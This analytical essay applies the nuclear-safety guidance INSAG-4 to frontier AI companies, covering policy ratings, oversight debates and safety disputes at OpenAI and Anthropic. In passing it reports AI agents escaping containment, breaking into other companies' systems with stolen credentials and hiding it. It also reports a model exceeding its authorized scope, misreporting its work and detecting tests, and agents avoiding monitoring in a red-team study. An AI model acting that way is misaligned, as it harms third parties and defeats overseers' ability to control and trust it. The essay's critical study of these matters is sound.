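On the risk-culture criterion, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower. NVIDIA did best because it promised to make risk awareness part of engineers' daily work, interview them about early warning signs and hold regular drills. xAI got half marks, partly for saying it might survey its employees. The three culture criteria together make up only 2.5 per cent of a company's total score.

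Anthropic's score of 90 per cent for speak-up culture is based on firmer promises. Staff can anonymously report violations to the executive responsible for the policy, or to the board if the report is about that executive. This resembles the "appeal route" in INSAG-4's appendix. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Anyone who has seen its contracts can check this. These scores are for a policy from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

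Stelling and colleagues rated companies' documents rather than their conduct, and they acknowledge that the two can differ. xAI has the second-highest average for culture and committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing and limits. A company with good habits and a terse policy would score lower than its conduct deserved. The low scores therefore establish that eight companies have promised very little that anyone could hold them to, but not that their risk cultures are poor. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

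### What INSAG-4 takes for granted

INSAG-4 begins with a legislature and a strong regulator, but AI companies are only partly subject to this kind of oversight. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on the developers of the riskiest general-purpose models. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and a company may promise less if the law holds it to its own promises.

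In place of federal legislation, the United States currently has a voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. INSAG-4 assumes a regulator with the power to make a company stop, but a voluntary accord does not by itself give anyone that power.

INSAG-4 also assumes that one operating organization carries formal responsibility for safety. An AI model may run inside many other companies' products, and if the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), strangers can run it on their own machines. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how responsibility can then shift to the user. For example, when a medical chatbot recommends the wrong medicine, the blame may fall on the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake. The paper compares this to the blaming of the operators at Chernobyl. The problem is smaller when the developer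 runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can monitor how people use the model and withdraw it.

The nuclear industry could also list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas AI developers know much less about what their systems might do. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident from July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and compromised another company's systems. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has said that model tests cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

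A good answer to INSAG-4's question "What can go wrong?" would therefore include a way to look for new dangers. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored 0 per cent on identifying previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. This is probably more worrying than the low scores for risk culture, because staff cannot give an issue the attention it warrants if nobody has noticed it.

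Written procedures are better, at least for the biggest decisions. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored 50 per cent or more for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model, though many of them also contain phrases like "may consider" that allow the company to do otherwise. Everyday work is less orderly. Kroll and colleagues say software teams usually record changes in their goals and requirements informally, if at all, though their tools keep a complete history of the code. An AI company could therefore have better records than most nuclear plants if it also wrote down its reasons.

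### Obstacles inside the companies

Safety cultures usually form around a danger that everyone recognizes, but people in AI disagree about what the danger is. Wasil and colleagues want regulators to limit the risk that AI systems escape human control and cause human extinction. Kroll and colleagues reject this framing and think it draws attention away from the harm done by real systems in use. Both groups want companies to take safety more seriously, but they would often disagree about whether an issue had received the attention warranted by its significance. INSAG-4 does not specify who should settle such disagreements. Nuclear engineers often didn't need it to, because they agreed on the main hazards.

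Nuclear workers and pilots work near the hazard every day. The worst harms from AI would be rare or lie in the future, and would mostly fall on people outside the company, so daily experience does little to keep employees alert. Other industries build habits with checklists and drills, but these work best for familiar risks. Many AI developers also took their norms from start-ups, which prize speed, or from academic research, where few people expect their work to hurt anyone. These norms are hard to change once a company has hired people who share them.

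Risk analysis, red-teaming and audits are partial remedies. Risk analysis makes people think about future harms before they make a decision. In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, which gives staff a regular chance to see it fail. Companies can make all three routine, so they are a reasonable answer to the lack of habits. They are a weaker answer to the disagreement about risks, since somebody still has to choose what to analyse and attack. A company that does not care about safety will also treat audits as paperwork, so audits work best where the culture is already decent, though a published audit could at least make a bad culture public.

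### The part that fits best

Most of INSAG-4 is about running a finished plant, whereas frontier AI developers spend much of their effort on research and design. Its five paragraphs on research and design organizations fit these developers surprisingly well, especially the duty to watch for findings that call an earlier safety analysis into question.

If researchers elsewhere publish a way around a common safeguard, or discover that a standard test misses a dangerous ability, an auditor could ask an AI company which of its earlier safety conclusions it reopened, who made that decision and how long it took. The answers can be dated and checked, and people can ask these questions without agreeing on which AI risk is the worst. Nobody properly answered a similar question after the discovery at Ignalina.

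INSAG-4 pictured researchers, designers and operators in separate organizations with formal channels between them. At an AI company they may work in the same building, which makes it easier to pass on a warning, but they also answer to the same chief executive, who may be eager to launch. Barkett and colleagues argue that safety teams and product teams still have different information and incentives, and that concerns may never reach the people who decide. They recommend that companies record each safety objection, answer it in writing and escalate it outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. These records would help outsiders as well as staff because, like the recorded decision to delay the inspection at Davis-Besse, they would be evidence from before the outcome was known.

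### Culture as something to install

Kroll and colleagues warn that a company cannot install a safety culture as it would an operating system, a comparison they take from Susan Silbey. They give the example of an official critic, whom a company can appoint to challenge its plans. Experiments with devil's advocates found limited effects when the others knew that the dissent was only an exercise. They say that permission to speak is not enough either, and that the organization must agree beforehand to treat a certain kind of concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time.

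They find a precedent in the technology industry itself. Large internet companies practise site reliability engineering, in which a service gets an "error budget", a set amount of failure that the company will tolerate. Once the service has used it up, new features have to wait. Executives can usually overrule this, but they then have to explain the decision in a written review. An error budget works in a similar way to INSAG-4's example of a restart delayed for safety reasons, except that the company commits to the delay in advance.

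The precedent is limited because downtime is easy to measure and costs the company money, so the company's interests mostly coincide with its customers'. Kroll and colleagues accept this, and conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example from regulation. They are right to warn about installing a culture, but the example also suggests that a company can install some of the rules that support one. An assessor might do well to look for these rules first, because it is much easier to find out whether a company has ever delayed a launch under its own rule than whether its managers are sincerely committed to safety.

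### Oversight or self-regulation

Barkett and colleagues doubt that internal culture can be enough, even when everyone is sincere. They draw on "normalization of deviance", an idea developed from a study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. People depart from a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to see the departure as normal. In AI, each release without a catastrophe makes the next one easier to approve, and this can happen even while staff complete every safety process. They argue that strong internal culture is necessary but needs independent oversight to work as intended. They want outside evaluators who do not depend on AI companies for money or access and who can publish what they find.

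Their best evidence is the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of its safety certification on behalf of the American aviation regulator. AI companies are in a similar position, since they mostly write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

Barkett and colleagues studied only disasters and near-disasters, so they cannot say how often the same pressures end harmlessly, as they more or less admit. Outside oversight can also fail, as it did at Davis-Besse, but the NRC's involvement there left a record that its Inspector General could examine afterwards. Purely internal decisions at an AI company might leave no comparable record.

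In the October 2026 opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj is more hopeful about what companies can do for themselves. He calls the largest AI firms "hostages of one another" because if one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow. He considers government regulation essential, but argues that companies should act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences, and that the nuclear industry managed to do so.

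American nuclear companies set a precedent in 1979 when they founded INPO, their own oversight body, within a year of the accident at Three Mile Island. Kroll and colleagues are generally wary of self-regulation, but they count nuclear power among the industries that changed once they recognized that their survival depended on safety.

But the nuclear companies had several advantages. They had just seen one accident threaten all of them, and INPO had the backing of the NRC, which could close plants. Most of them also had regional monopolies, so they could share what they learned without helping a competitor. AI companies compete directly for customers and researchers, and when one delays, the others can gain. A serious accident might change how they see their common interest.

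INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which encourages companies to be frank with its inspectors. An equivalent for AI might therefore make companies safer without making it much easier for outsiders to judge any one of them.

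## Safety culture as an accusation: OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

No body like INPO inspects AI companies, so the public hears about their safety cultures mostly from former employees and campaigners. Most accusations of poor safety culture have been against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models.

### Leike's resignation, May 2024

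Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Aaronson recalled in *Openness on OpenAI* that the resignation shocked him and others on the team, which OpenAI was dividing among its other teams.

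In reply, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but he did not specify what that was.

The complaint about computing power was the easiest part to check. In 2023 OpenAI had promised this research 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported after the resignations, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got it. OpenAI's usage records would show whether it did, but outsiders cannot see them. A related dispute that month ended quickly because a journalist had the documents. Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman apologized, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

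### Robinson's essay, October 2026

According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. He resigned and published his reasons in The Atlantic at the beginning of October 2026.

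Robinson was writing after a summer of security incidents at OpenAI. In July the company disclosed that a group of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked into other companies that summer and tried to hide what they had done. Robinson considered such mistakes typical of a company where people work with so much "speed and flexibility".

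OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", he wrote. His main argument, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) summarizes it, was that trial and error inevitably produces failures, and that the stakes of each failure grow with the technology's capabilities. A method that worked for early chatbots could therefore end in an intolerable failure. He thought testing before release would not remove the problem, because models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently afterwards. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or airlines, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

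OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The first three measures respond to the summer's failures. Only the last addresses Robinson's complaint about pace, and outsiders cannot easily test that assurance.

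A better defence of trial and error, which OpenAI has long made, is that gradual release lets people find problems while they are still small. INSAG-4 also treats errors as a source of experience. On this view, the Hugging Face breach was a useful warning that did bearable harm. But the defence holds only if small failures reliably come before large ones and the company corrects the cause each time instead of the symptom. Robinson doubted that OpenAI was careful enough for this to work.

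Robinson did not accuse his colleagues of bad motives, and wrote that they "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". His charge is closer to INSAG-4 than Leike's is, because under INSAG-4's definition good intentions cannot make up for poor arrangements. Robinson had also watched the company work for years, which avoids some of the usual danger of inferring a culture from its accidents, but readers have to take his observations on trust. He was perhaps too hopeful in writing that AI companies don't know how to work this carefully "but other people do". Nuclear engineers could teach AI companies to plan and to build in back-ups, but not how an AI agent is likely to get around those back-ups.

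### Three dismissals

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. Wang was a program manager. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter, and each posted their own account of events on X.

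Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he replied. Balesni wrote that the company said he spoke too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to Wang, OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff never removed it, although she had asked them to.

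OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons for the dismissals.

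The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Neither disputes that OpenAI gave the handling of information as its reason, or that Korbak's job included talking to METR. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations that OpenAI keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and protect open discussion.

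They disagree about whether the three broke the rules, and whether that was why OpenAI dismissed them. Access logs, messages and the text of the policies could largely settle the first question. The motive is harder to establish, because a company can use a real violation as a pretext. The best evidence would be how OpenAI had treated similar violations by people who did not work on safety, which an auditor with access to personnel files could check. OpenAI's silence about the details is weak evidence either way, since employers often have legal and privacy reasons not to discuss dismissals.

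The letter also claimed that the dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and making employees afraid to speak. This could be true even if every dismissal was justified, because employees react to what they believe happened. INSAG-4 warned managers against applying sanctions in a way that teaches people to hide errors, and unexplained dismissals carry a similar risk. But anonymous staff surveys from before and after October would be better evidence of how the remaining employees felt than the claims of three people who had just lost their jobs.

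### The statement against Anthropic

The accusation against Anthropic came from outside the company. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They argued that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI), "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

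In *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signers within a week. The signers included Nobel laureates, safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so one faction's interests are unlikely to explain the statement. But few of them could have observed Anthropic's work from the inside, and some run AI companies of their own.

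*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's three charges. The first is that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it. Anyone can check this by comparing its share prospectus with its public warnings. Even if the Center is right about the wording, that does not prove insincerity, because a company might believe that someone will build such systems anyway and that it would be more careful than its rivals. But most companies competing to build them could make the same argument, so it does little to reassure outsiders.

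The second charge is that Anthropic weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026 by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. This is the best documented of the three charges, since Anthropic published both versions of the policy. The company's reason was that stopping alone while less careful competitors continued might leave the world less safe. A nuclear operator could not use that reason to keep a damaged reactor running, because closing it removes a danger whatever other plants do, but whether one AI company's pause reduces the total danger depends on its rivals. The change made Anthropic's restraint conditional on other companies' behaviour, and INSAG-4's "overriding priority" contains no such condition.

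The third charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A draft federal bill that the company had shared with congressional offices had leaked a month earlier. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and rejects this explanation, arguing that people take a circulated bill to be what a company is asking for. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judges the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. A bill's text can show what a company proposed, but people will still disagree about whether the proposal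 was good for safety.

Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, also called its safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)". That is a reasonable impression, but another informed observer could reach a different one from the same facts.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October, is more useful, though it concerns the company's evidence and not its culture. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring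 was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider relying on published documents would therefore have formed too favourable a view, but Anthropic did give a critical reviewer material that the public had not seen.

### What kind of charge each one is

Most of these accusations involve both structure and attitudes, in INSAG-4's terms, but in different proportions.

| Charge | Mainly concerns | What documents could settle |
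|---|---|---|
| OpenAI put products before safety (Leike) | Attitudes, with a complaint about resources | How much computing power the team received |
| OpenAI relies on trial and error and takes too little care (Robinson) | Structure | Which safeguards were in place and how long reviews took, but not whether that was enough |
| OpenAI dismissed three people for putting safety first | Attitudes of managers | Whether they broke the rules, and how OpenAI treated similar cases |
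| The dismissals made others afraid to speak | Attitudes of staff | Survey results and the use of reporting channels, if OpenAI has kept them |
| Anthropic weakened its safety pledges | Structure | Nearly everything, from published policies |
| Anthropic lobbied for weaker laws | Conduct outside the company | What it asked for, but not whether the result would be less safe |
| Anthropic uses safety as branding | Attitudes of leaders | Very little |

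Settling a charge with documents can narrow the argument, even when that charge is not the most important one. For example, Leike's broader charge would be harder to believe if OpenAI's records showed that the Superalignment team had received all the computing power it was promised.

### INSAG-4's questions, put to OpenAI and Anthropic

The questions in INSAG-4's appendix offer another way to examine these disputes, because they apply to both companies whether or not anyone has accused them. In applying them, this section reads "plant manager" as "chief executive" and "starting up a plant" as "training or releasing a model".

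**Can junior staff take safety concerns directly to the top, and do they know how?** On paper, Anthropic's route was much clearer than OpenAI's when SaferAI rated their frameworks in 2025. But outsiders cannot know how many reports staff make, how many reach the chief executive, or what happens next. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. No single company could deliver that, so a public letter was a sensible choice even if internal routes were working.

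INSAG-4 calls for rewarding and publicly recognizing people who raise concerns, which is more than not punishing them. The OpenAI memo included the sentence "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Even if that is entirely true, it doesn't show that they are rewarded. Wang wrote after her dismissal that the opposite message was clear to everyone still at the company. Promotion and bonus records would help show whether either company rewards people who raise concerns, particularly if they covered the later careers of people who had objected to a launch. Outsiders don't have those records and would hear mainly about the cases that went badly.

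**How does the safety head's standing compare with that of other heads?** Titles are a poor guide. Sutskever was a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, yet the team he led with Leike reportedly didn't get the computing power it was promised. In September 2026 Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety head, publicly explained why the company had cancelled a launch. This suggests she had some standing but does not establish that the decision was hers. In 2024 Anthropic gave responsibility for its scaling policy to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, and few people in the company could have had more authority. But INSAG-4 also calls for safety oversight to be independent of the work it oversees, and a chief science officer is partly responsible for making models more capable. To judge a safety head's standing, an outsider would need to know how often they had objected to a decision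 and who then prevailed.

It is mostly unknown whether rewards at OpenAI and Anthropic reflect safety. Anthropic has to disclose how it pays its top executives because it sold shares to the American public, while OpenAI had not sold shares to the public by late November 2026. These disclosures don't cover the bonuses of the engineers who make daily decisions. Anthropic's offering raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and employees who hold shares gain when the company grows. INSAG-4 warned against incentives based on output alone, and shares can create a similar incentive unless investors expect accidents to be expensive.

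Both companies do better on another of the appendix's questions, whether managers have considered asking for an external review. Altman announced in September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. In October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes a three-week test of the company's monitoring by two researchers, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, who had deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, when the test began. OpenAI reported the same month that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Its decision to invite the test suggests that it wanted more than praise. But METR's findings describe the system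 as of July, so they do not show whether evaluators' access narrowed after the October dismissals, as the three had feared.

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns. Geo News (2026) reports in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* that the company confirmed the cancellation. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

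This is real evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company stopped the launch of a finished model over its own test results while competitors were releasing theirs. Two things weaken this evidence somewhat. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop, since customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The news also came within about a day of a White House meeting on AI safety, when looking cautious was unusually valuable.

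Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A delay without an incident or a failed test is arguably a stronger sign of commitment than OpenAI's cancellation, but it is harder to verify, because outsiders do not know whether the run would otherwise have been ready in time. Internal schedules from before the announcement would show this.

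INSAG's question was mainly about what managers tell their own staff. Both companies explained their decisions to the public, but only employees know whether their managers gave the same reasons internally and whether staff believed them.
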